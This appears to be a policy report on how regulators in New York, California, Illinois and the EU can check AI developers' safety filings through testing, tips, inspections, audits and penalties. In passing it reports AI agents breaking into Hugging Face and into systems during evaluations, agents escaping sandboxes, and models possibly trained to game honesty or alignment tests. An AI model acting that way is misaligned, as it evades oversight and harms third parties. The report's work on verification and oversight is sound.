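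The experiment randomised the audits but not which income was reported by an outside party, so differences between people may explain part of the gap. For example, people who prefer to hide income may choose work that pays in cash. The auditors also couldn't find all undeclared income, and cash is particularly hard to trace, so the true rate for self-reported income may have been higher than 37%. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold would be hard to explain by personality alone.

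In the Danish experiment, threatening letters made people declare more of the income they reported themselves but had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was little left to correct. Norwegian firms did not respond when the environmental agency announced more frequent audits. A letter addressed to one taxpayer may be more alarming than a general announcement, and the Danish experiment was also much larger, so it could detect smaller effects.

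An official who spends most of her time checking facts that others already report will find few false statements, even if there are many elsewhere in the filing. She should not expect 37% of an AI developer's unwitnessed statements to be false, however, because large companies have lawyers, more people who know the truth, and different reasons to lie.

### Which facts about AI have an outside witness

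A developer's reported purchases of computing power can be checked against the records of cloud providers and chip sellers. If the developer owns its data centre, the electricity supplier's records can help too. An Nvidia H100 chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 32,000 chips that could reach the American threshold in 90 days would therefore need about 45 megawatts, as much as more than 35,000 American homes use on average. A developer could hardly hide that from its electricity supplier. But the supplier, like a cloud provider, may be unable to tell training from ordinary use, so a company could report all its electricity use and still understate its training.

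Millions of customers know when a new version of a model comes out and what it can do. An official can compare release dates with the transparency reports that the law requires.

Outside evaluators are the best source of information on part of a developer's safety practice. If a developer declares that independent experts tested a model before release, an official can ask those experts when they had access, to which version, and with which safeguards switched off. The Commission asked the developers about evaluators, but it could check the answers with the evaluators. Evaluators may be cautious, since a developer can refuse to invite them back and may have made them sign a confidentiality agreement. They also know only about the tests they ran.

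Officials can check a developer's report of an event against another account when the event affected somebody else who noticed it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own records, according to Hardwareluxx, so an official could compare its account of the attack with OpenAI's. The Australian government could not have provided such an account for Medicare in June, because it had not noticed the break-in.

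Much of what a safety framework covers is invisible to outsiders. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so no customer had used it. Outsiders also cannot see how a developer's staff use a model internally, or whether a safeguard was on. The public learned from OpenAI that its monitoring software was not running on the July tests. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only after searching more than 140,000 evaluation runs, which no regulator could have searched without visiting the company.

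In Denmark, only about a twentieth of income lacked an outside report. The share of a safety framework that no outsider can report on is surely much larger, since most of a framework describes what staff will do before release. A cloud provider could in theory report more, for example by confirming that a customer's model weights were on a machine with no internet connection. However, a provider that owns part of the developer may not report reliably.

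### Testing released models

A state that doubts a developer's claims about a released model can check them by using the model. New York will do this at Binghamton University. Governor Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in January 2026, with $30 million from a group of donors and $25 million from the state, according to SUNY (2026). She launched its testing programme on 10 November. The interim directors are Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist who oversees research at Columbia University, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026).

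The centre's researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. Some of their work will aim to improve defences rather than check companies. Morrisett told CBS News he wanted to find ways to stop agents escaping from their sandboxes.

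Suppose a developer claims in its transparency report that its model almost never helps with requests to make a biological weapon. The researchers could send it 1,000 such requests. If it gave useful help with 50 of them, the claim would be false. If it refused every time, they could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.3% (roughly three divided by the number of requests). That figure applies only to requests like the ones they sent, and a determined criminal would try others.

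Tests can also check whether developers watch for customers who misuse their models, as many state they do. Researchers could open accounts, attempt things that the rules forbid, and record how long the developer takes to respond. The accounts would need to look like any other customer's, because a developer that recognised the university's accounts could treat them with special care.

A developer's claim can be false even when its model tests well. The company may have corrected a fault after filing its report, so the model researchers test in June is safer than the one it released in March. DIGIT could ask developers to keep every released version available for testing. A developer may also train a model to do well on a well-known test, as xAI may have done with its honesty benchmark. Researchers also can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a separate filter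 blocked the request. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter.

The greater limit is that the centre depends on public disclosure, as Engadget noted. It cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally, or find out whether staff ran the tests they promised. If researchers discover a serious fault in an afternoon, the developer may have skipped its tests, run them badly, or known about the fault and released the model anyway. The official has a strong reason to ask which, but she cannot tell from the researchers' test alone.

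The AI Act lets European officials demand access to a model for evaluation. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the technical means by which a developer must provide that access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office can also consult a panel of 60 outside experts and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who advises it on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

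The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to depend on developers' accounts, as etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026) reported in September. It should learn more from these than from a public account, particularly about what a model can do without its filters, but it will learn little more about what the developer's staff did.

### Hearing employees and customers

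An employee can expose any of the four kinds of false statement, including those about practice that outsiders couldn't otherwise check. An engineer may know that the team skipped a test, or that someone turned off the monitoring to make a job run faster. If she gives the date and the name of the system, the official can ask the company for the specific record.

The AI Office has three channels for tips and complaints, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains who can use each. Employees and contractors can report through a secure inbox, follow the report's progress and answer further questions, all anonymously. Follow-up questions are valuable because a first message often leaves out details that an official needs.

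Companies that build products on a developer's model can use a separate channel to complain that the developer has broken its duties on documentation, risk evaluation, cybersecurity or incident reporting. They have to identify themselves and set out a reasoned case, which a business that relies on the model may hesitate to do. Their evidence will also be mostly about the documents they received and how the model behaves, since they cannot see what happens inside the developer either.

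The third channel is a general complaints tool for individuals and organisations. It excludes the duties that apply to general-purpose models, so people cannot use it to report a developer they believe has ignored its own safety framework. A hospital whose website was attacked by an AI agent might struggle to find the right form. New York will let any member of the public report a safety incident, which avoids this problem but will probably produce more reports that lead nowhere.

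A false statement can go undetected by all of these channels if nobody reports it. Perhaps only a few people know the truth, and an engineer on a team of five may expect her colleagues to guess that she reported it. Staff also may not know what the company has told the regulator. An engineer who sees that a test did not take place has little reason to report it if she doesn't know that her employer declared that it did. DIGIT could help by asking developers to show staff the parts of each filing that describe their work.

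The official has to use a tip without exposing its source. If she asks one developer about one test on one day, the company will know that someone tipped her off. She could instead ask every developer on the register for its test records from that month. This makes some work for the other developers, but it hides the reason for her request and lets her compare records across developers.

An employee may also be wrong or have seen only part of what happened. For example, the team might have run the missing test a week later on another system. Tips are therefore most useful for deciding what to request, and an official who receives none should not assume that nothing is wrong.

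### Ten claims and the remote evidence for them

The claims below are typical of those developers make in frameworks and related reports. "None" means that an official at her desk has no independent evidence to check the claim against. She could still request the company's records, and an employee could come forward.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Independent remote evidence | How the claim could still be false |
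|---|---|---|---|
| We publish our current framework and review it every year | Documents; the review is practice | Dated copies of each version | Nobody seriously reviewed the text |
| We publish a transparency report with every new model | Documents | Release dates that customers can confirm | The developer calls a new model a minor update |
| Training this model took 2 × 10^26 operations | Practice | Cloud, chip and electricity records | The developer counts some training as ordinary use |
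| Our released model refuses to help make biological weapons | Practice | Tests by state researchers | It fails on requests that nobody tried, or failed before an update |
| Independent experts tested the model before release | Practice | The experts' own account | They had little time, or tested a different version |
| We detect and stop customers who misuse the model | Practice | Test accounts; customers whose access the developer ended | The developer recognised the test accounts |
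| We report every critical safety incident on time | Events | Victims, journalists and outside researchers | Nobody outside noticed the incident |
| Only approved staff can copy unreleased weights | Practice | None | An unapproved copy left no trace outside the company |
| We assess the risks of each model before staff use it internally | Practice | None | Staff began using the model first |
| We monitor our agents whenever they work internally | Practice | None | Someone switched the monitoring off, or it never covered some machines |

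## When to send inspectors or independent auditors

Outsiders cannot check some of a developer's most important claims about its own practice. An official who wants to know whether only approved staff copied the model weights, or whether anyone switched off the monitoring, has to visit the company or send someone else. She must decide what justifies a visit, who should make it, what they may see and how they will keep that information secret.

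In New York she would also need a new law or the developer's consent, because DIGIT has no express power to enter a company. Some developers have begun to let outsiders in, but they choose the outsiders themselves.

### What should trigger a visit

The most obvious reason to visit a developer is a discrepancy it can't explain. Suppose a developer tells DIGIT that its monitoring covered every agent run in May, but an employee reports that the monitoring was off on a particular day. DIGIT should first ask about this in writing, since the explanation may be mundane. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, an inspector can compare the monitoring records with those of the machines that ran the agents. However, if officials visit only after finding a discrepancy, they will never visit a developer whose false filings are consistent with each other.

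Inspectors need to arrive within days of an incident, because a company can unintentionally destroy evidence when it repairs its systems. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board when it rebuilt Artifactory on 4 July 2026, a week before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator could require developers to preserve the relevant logs as soon as they suspect an incident.

Choosing developers at random reaches those that have given no cause for suspicion and shows how common a problem is across the register, but it is a poor way to find the worst offenders. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). Those factories complied only slightly better. When the regulator chose for itself, it sent inspectors to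 the dirtiest factories, and the researchers estimated that these visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

Inspecting on a fixed cycle covers every company, but each company knows when to expect inspectors and can tidy its records beforehand. DIGIT could avoid this by promising to visit every developer at least once a year without announcing the date.

### How many visits are enough

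Most financial crime supervisors can visit only a small share of their firms. England's regulator of solicitors inspected 317 of the 5,569 firms it supervised for money laundering in the year to April 2025, or about 6%. If it chose firms at random at that rate, a firm would have an 89% chance of going two years without an inspection, and the average time between inspections would be almost 18 years.

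Suppose New York's register has ten developers and officials draw three at random for inspection each year. Each developer has a 70% chance of avoiding inspection in any one year, a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) over two years, and a 17% chance over five. Officials have little reason to accept these odds with only ten developers to inspect, though a regulator responsible for thousands of law firms may have no choice.

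Visiting all ten developers would take only about 12 full-time staff if six inspectors spent eight weeks at each, or 480 person-weeks a year. At $400,000 per person, including overheads, the staff would cost $4.8 million, just under half of what the state has budgeted for the RAISE Act.

One visit a year may be too few. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An inspector who came every June would see all three long after staff had started using them. Four short visits a year, each after a quarterly risk summary, would suit such a company better than one long visit.

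If officials visit every developer, random selection is useful mainly for choosing which records to check. Suppose a developer's monitoring software missed 2% of its agent runs. An inspector who draws 50 runs at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one missed run, and with 150 runs the chance rises to 95%. These figures are nearly the same whether the developer had a hundred thousand runs or a billion, so a small team can test a claim about monitoring coverage even at a very large company. But the inspector has to draw from a complete list of runs, so she should compare the list with records of chip use in case the developer left out a group of machines.

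### Experts, standards and trust

Money is not the main obstacle to inspecting AI developers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* for August 2026. That is almost seven times New York's budget for the act.

People who can judge whether a test of a frontier model was sound are hard to find, since many of them work for the developers. But much of an inspection doesn't need them. An auditor who normally checks access logs at banks could establish whether two people approved every copy of the model's weights, and the specialists could spend their time on the tests.

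Inspectors have few settled standards to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers was premature. There is no agreed method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may only have taught the model to do well on alignment tests. An inspector can therefore confirm that staff ran a test and recorded the result honestly, without knowing whether a good result means that the model is safe.

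Developers must also trust visitors with trade secrets. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the two sides found it hard to agree because the information a company most wants to protect can also be what a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

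Of these three shortages, the lack of standards will probably last longest. A government can hire experts and pass a law giving them access, but standards depend on measurements that scientists have yet to invent. This is a good reason to start with claims about practice, such as who approved what and when, which ordinary auditing methods can already check.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

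METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what inside access adds. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw data on training and computing power, reviewed results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI helping with the research.

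METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. Infobae reported METR's warning that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

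Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. An official relying on the company's published report would have had only the 1.7 figure.

With inside access, METR also found reasons to doubt some of what it heard. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

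METR also read both the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

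In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

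Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so the sentence in the public report was not plainly false. But readers did not learn how close to two the estimate was or how unsure the company was of it. Without visiting the company, an official could have learned this only by obtaining the private version.

Reviewers can find some faults in a developer's report without inside access. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey. An expert who had read only the report could probably have raised some of the same objections.

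The public can't check much of METR's work on the November assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one to keep it from a regulator, whose inspectors could read it under a duty of confidence and publish only their conclusions.

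METR's October 2026 review of how OpenAI monitors its own agents also found weaknesses that were not previously known.

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, so the case shows what a willing company can reveal. A developer with more to hide could refuse, and without a legal right of access, nobody could force it to accept an evaluator.

### What visitors may see and how they protect it

Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement, separate from the November assessment, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architectures.

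Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need the company's permission to publish. At the middle level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level, where it has similar publication rights and much deeper access.

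An inspector might need to see architectural details that METR can't, such as the number of parameters the model uses for each token. The usual estimate of training operations depends on that number. If Anthropic kept it secret, an official checking whether a model passed the computing threshold would have to work from records of chip use instead.

Who is present at an interview also matters. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA. An engineer is more likely to admit that her team skipped a test if her manager isn't listening.

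A state office could copy METR's system for protecting secrets, which sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. Company laptops also help protect secrets, because visitors can read documents without taking them out of the developer's systems.

State inspectors could work the same way, copying a document only when they need it as evidence. Any law that lets DIGIT make visits should also exempt inspectors' notes from the state's freedom of information law, because the RAISE Act's exemptions protect only certain filings.

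### The Qualified Intermediary programme and UBS

A government with too few inspectors can let private auditors do the checking. American tax officials tried this with foreign banks starting in 2001, under the Qualified Intermediary programme.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to tax American investment income that passed through foreign banks, but could not easily inspect those banks. A bank that joined the IRS's programme identified its own customers, applied the right rate of tax and reported its American customers to the IRS. In return, it did not have to disclose its foreign customers' names. The bank hired an outside auditor, who reviewed its work twice during each six-year agreement.

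The Swiss bank UBS joined the programme at the start. Some of its American clients did not want the IRS to know about their accounts, so bankers helped them put the accounts in the names of offshore companies. The files then contained forms showing a foreign owner, and an auditor who checked the forms could find them in order. The Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2007 that the programme did not require auditors to follow up signs of fraud.

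A Senate investigation heard in 2008 that UBS had about 19,000 undeclared accounts for American clients, holding roughly $18 billion. Much of the evidence came from Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had approached the authorities in 2007. In February 2009 the bank admitted helping Americans conceal accounts and agreed to pay $780 million.

The auditors followed procedures that mostly tested documents, but the fraud concerned who really owned the money. Their failure to detect it does not show that they were corrupt. An AI auditor could fail in the same way by confirming that a developer has a signed approval for every release without asking whether the people who signed had read the test results.

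The IRS later moved further towards self-certification. Since 2014, a responsible officer at each bank has had to certify compliance periodically after a review, which the bank's own staff may carry out if they are sufficiently independent.

### Auditors paid by the firm they audit

Auditors may also find a problem and keep quiet about it to please their client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment in Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

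The state required certain factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and send the results to the regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. For two years, the researchers changed this system for 233 randomly chosen factories and left it in place for 240 others.

In the second group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Independent engineers visited some of the factories soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched the engineers'.

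Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The better audits also led the factories to reduce their pollution.

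The researchers made several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. A fixed fee would probably achieve little if the factory could still fire an auditor who gave it a bad report.

New York could copy most of the design. DIGIT already divides its costs among registrants, so it could collect auditors' fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. A second team could repeat a fifth of each audit. This would work well for access logs, where two honest auditors should count the same number of unapproved copies, but less well for judgements about catastrophic risk, where honest experts may disagree and officials would have no correct answer to score them against. And with only three or four capable auditors, a developer could soon guess which one it would get, even if DIGIT chose at random.

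METR's position combines features of the two systems in Gujarat. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic doesn't pay METR but did choose it, and can presumably choose another evaluator. METR still published a finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration. One critical report is encouraging, but an evaluator that expects to need the company's cooperation next year still has a reason to be lenient.

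### Audit laws and proposals in the United States

Illinois has gone furthest, with the compulsory annual audits in SB 315. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), which compared the bill with California's law, the auditor's report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign to certify the results, and the attorney general and the emergency management agency can read them.

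The Illinois auditors therefore have a wider task than those at UBS, but developers choose and pay them, as the Gujarat factories chose and paid their auditors. They must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few exist for frontier AI. AI auditors are also scarce. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the supply "virtually non-existent", though they had an interest in saying so because they were opposing an earlier version of a California bill.

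California has started by regulating auditors. The legislature removed a compulsory annual audit from SB 53 before passing it. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But as Mondaq explains, neither law requires developers to have an audit.

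Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with California's AI laws. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have an interest likely to affect their objectivity. They may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

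SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. The law also gives companies a reason to be audited, because if someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's having had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording is vague, but it may lead a company's lawyers to look for an auditor who is likely to approve.

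Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom issued an order that went beyond them. He asked for advice on requiring frontier developers to house a verification organisation inside their laboratories, where it would conduct regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News. He also asked whether such organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers publish or file.

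The recommendations came out on 18 November. They propose that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News reported. They would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. The announcement did not mention placing verifiers in the laboratories, but they probably could not check a model during training from outside.

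| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who carries it out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | A third party hired by the developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | An auditor on the state register | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | A verification organisation designated by the state | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
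| California recommendations | Yes, at every stage | Independent verifiers | Proposed on 18 November 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | A verification organisation licensed by the federal government | Discussion draft from June 2026 |

The federal draft would entitle verifiers to access unredacted materials, staff and records, and its new federal centre could refer their findings to the attorney general. But developers would still hire the verifiers. A policy framework Anthropic published in June is closer to the Gujarat reforms, because it suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

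Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement when an evaluator becomes inconvenient, which is also when the public most needs independent evaluation.

### The case against going inside

Duplication is a better objection to inspections than cost, which matters little to companies of this size. An auditor for Illinois, a verifier for California, a federal licensee and the European Commission's evaluators could all ask a developer for the same logs. SB 813 requires the state to accept existing audits that meet substantially similar requirements. Other governments could do the same, provided the earlier auditor checked the same things.

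Leaks are a more serious concern. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. Two months later, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an address it had exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. An evaluator that works for several developers is an attractive target, because a thief might obtain all their secrets in one break-in. This is a strong reason to keep documents on the developers' own machines and not to give visitors a copy of the weights.

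Inspectors may also grow too close to the company. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. But when the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision after the 2008 crisis, he found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks. Rotating inspectors every year or two would help, but they would leave just as they learn how the company works.

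METR has acknowledged limits to its independence. In an earlier pilot with several companies, it secured the right to publish an industry-wide report without their approval. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

An inspection can also make people feel safer than they should. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave whole areas unreviewed.

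Krell is right if the six are supposed to find every danger in the company. They are much more likely to succeed with a narrow question, such as whether the monitoring covered a random sample of runs. But a developer or a politician may wrongly treat the answer as proof that the company is safe. AB 1405 partly guards against this by requiring auditors to describe the limits of their work. A state inspector's report should likewise list which claims she tested, how she chose the records and which systems the developer would not let her open.

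## Setting penalties that make a true filing pay

Even if an inspector proves that a filing was false, the developer may have done well out of it. A company that cares only about money gains by filing falsely unless

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false filing

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping some tests and declaring that it ran them. The penalty has to exceed $50 million if officials would discover this one time in five, and $100 million if they would discover it one time in ten.

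### Kaplow and Shavell's model

The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this condition in 1968. Catching offenders is expensive, so he argued that a state can save money by catching fewer and punishing each one more severely. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added the possibility that offenders report themselves.

In their model, an authority examines each company with probability *p* and fines it an amount *s* if it has broken the rule. A company breaks the rule only if it gains at least *p* × *s*, the fine it can expect on average. The authority then lets a company that has broken the rule report its own violation, pay a smaller amount, *r*, and avoid the examination. It will report if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*, so the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*. Breaking the rule costs as much on average as it did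 before, so the same companies break it, but now they all report it.

Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 companies, examines 10% of them at $200,000 each, and fines violators $10 million. The expected fine for a violation is $1 million, and 300 companies gain more than that by breaking the rule. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 100 companies and spends $20 million. If it lets companies that report themselves settle for $1 million, the 300 offenders do so, and it has to examine only 10% of the other 700, which costs $14 million. The rule still deters the same number of companies.

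The 70 remaining examinations find nothing, because every offender has already reported. If an official cancelled them to save money, a company that kept quiet would pay nothing, so nobody would pay $1 million to confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best examination rate in their model is always above zero.

Real companies often stay silent, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons. The discount may be too small, or a company may underestimate its chance of being caught. It may not know it has broken a rule, or it may know that its violation is unusually hard to detect.

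The last reason matters most for AI developers, who know which events left a trace outside the company. A developer might put the chance of discovery at 60% for a break-in at another company and 1% for an unapproved copy of its own model weights. If the fine was $1 million for a violation it reported and $10 million for one it hid and officials discovered, it would report the break-in and hide the copy. Officials would then mostly receive reports of violations they had a good chance of discovering anyway. To learn about the copy, they would have to inspect access logs more often or reduce the fine much further for reporting violations that outsiders cannot see.

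### What the current fines can deter

According to the New York State Senate, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file a disclosure statement or for leaving false information in one uncorrected. The office must first give notice and hold a hearing. The wording leaves some doubt about when the daily fine starts for false information. If it starts only when an official asks for a correction, a developer could hide an owner for two years, correct the entry the day after the request and owe almost nothing.

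For more serious violations, such as a false statement about compliance or an unreported incident, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) ties the amount to the severity of the violation. Latham & Watkins reported that Illinois has the same two limits. California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

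Legislators in California and New York had considered larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to the California State Assembly. An earlier text of New York's act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Violations* (2026), also allowed penalties of up to $10 million.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the AI Act's rules, giving incorrect or misleading information, or refusing access to a model, but only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

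A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might gain $100 million by hiding a fact, for example if doing so let it release a model several weeks earlier.

| Penalty | Maximum for this company | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, missing or false registration | $365,000 a year | Cannot deter it |
| New York and Illinois, other violations | $1 million, then $3 million each | Cannot deter it with one violation |
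| California | $1 million per violation | Cannot deter it with one violation |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | About 7% |

The company earns $1 million in less than 11 minutes, so an American fine of that size could not deter it even if detection were certain. California could reach a larger total by counting many violations, but if the chance of detection were 50%, a court would have to find more than 200 violations to deter the company.

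The European figure makes the deterrent look a little stronger than it is, because $1.5 billion is the maximum fine. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and must keep the fine proportionate. If the company expected a fine of $150 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%.

### What fines leave out

New York's act fines the company but sets no penalty for the person who decides what to write in the filing. The state's general criminal law makes it an offence to knowingly file a false document with a public office, and a felony to do so with intent to defraud the state. A prosecutor would have to prove that the signer knew the filing was false, which is difficult when the signer is a chief executive who relied on colleagues.

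A modest personal penalty could change behaviour more than a large corporate one. A $100,000 fine, or a ban on signing future declarations, would matter little to a $50 billion company but a lot to its head of safety. The penalty has to be large enough to notice, unlike the fines of a few hundred pounds that British courts imposed on company directors who had not verified their identities. Kaplow and Shavell found that threatening prison for those who stay silent makes it cheaper to induce others to report. In their basic model the threat costs society nothing, because everyone reports and nobody goes to prison.

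Personal liability can also discourage a company from confessing if the executive who makes that decision would be the one punished. The economists Angelucci and Han observe that corporate self-reporting schemes often protect the employees involved as well as the company. A signer who discovers a mistake and corrects it promptly should therefore face no personal penalty. Someone uninvolved in the original filing, such as an independent director, could decide whether the company reports a deliberate falsehood.

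Losing the right to operate would hurt a developer far more than New York's fines. The act's registration section bans operating without a current statement, but the only penalties it sets for doing so are fines and payment of unpaid fees. The attorney general could separately ask a court to stop persistent illegality under the state's Executive Law.

The EU can act faster, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the risk of serious damage is urgent and the evidence at first sight shows a violation. A company that earned $10 billion a year in Europe from one model would lose more than $800 million in sales for each month the model was off the market.

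Private lawsuits add only limited pressure to file truthfully. New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations of their acts. California has no express bar, according to Wilson Sonsini, but only its attorney general can seek the civil penalties. Safety staff in California can sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting dangers, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). People harmed by a model may still be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, and a false filing could be used as evidence against the developer.

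The harm from bad publicity and lost contracts is harder to quantify. A bank or hospital could reserve the right in its contract to leave if the developer's safety filings prove false. This threat would be strongest against a developer whose customers could easily switch to a competitor, and weak against one whose customers thought they couldn't do without its model.

### Discounts for companies that come forward

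The Justice Department has the most developed policy on leniency for companies that report themselves. The policy formally began in 2016 as a pilot programme for the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribes to foreign officials. In March 2026 the department extended a later version to nearly all corporate crime, as Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes.

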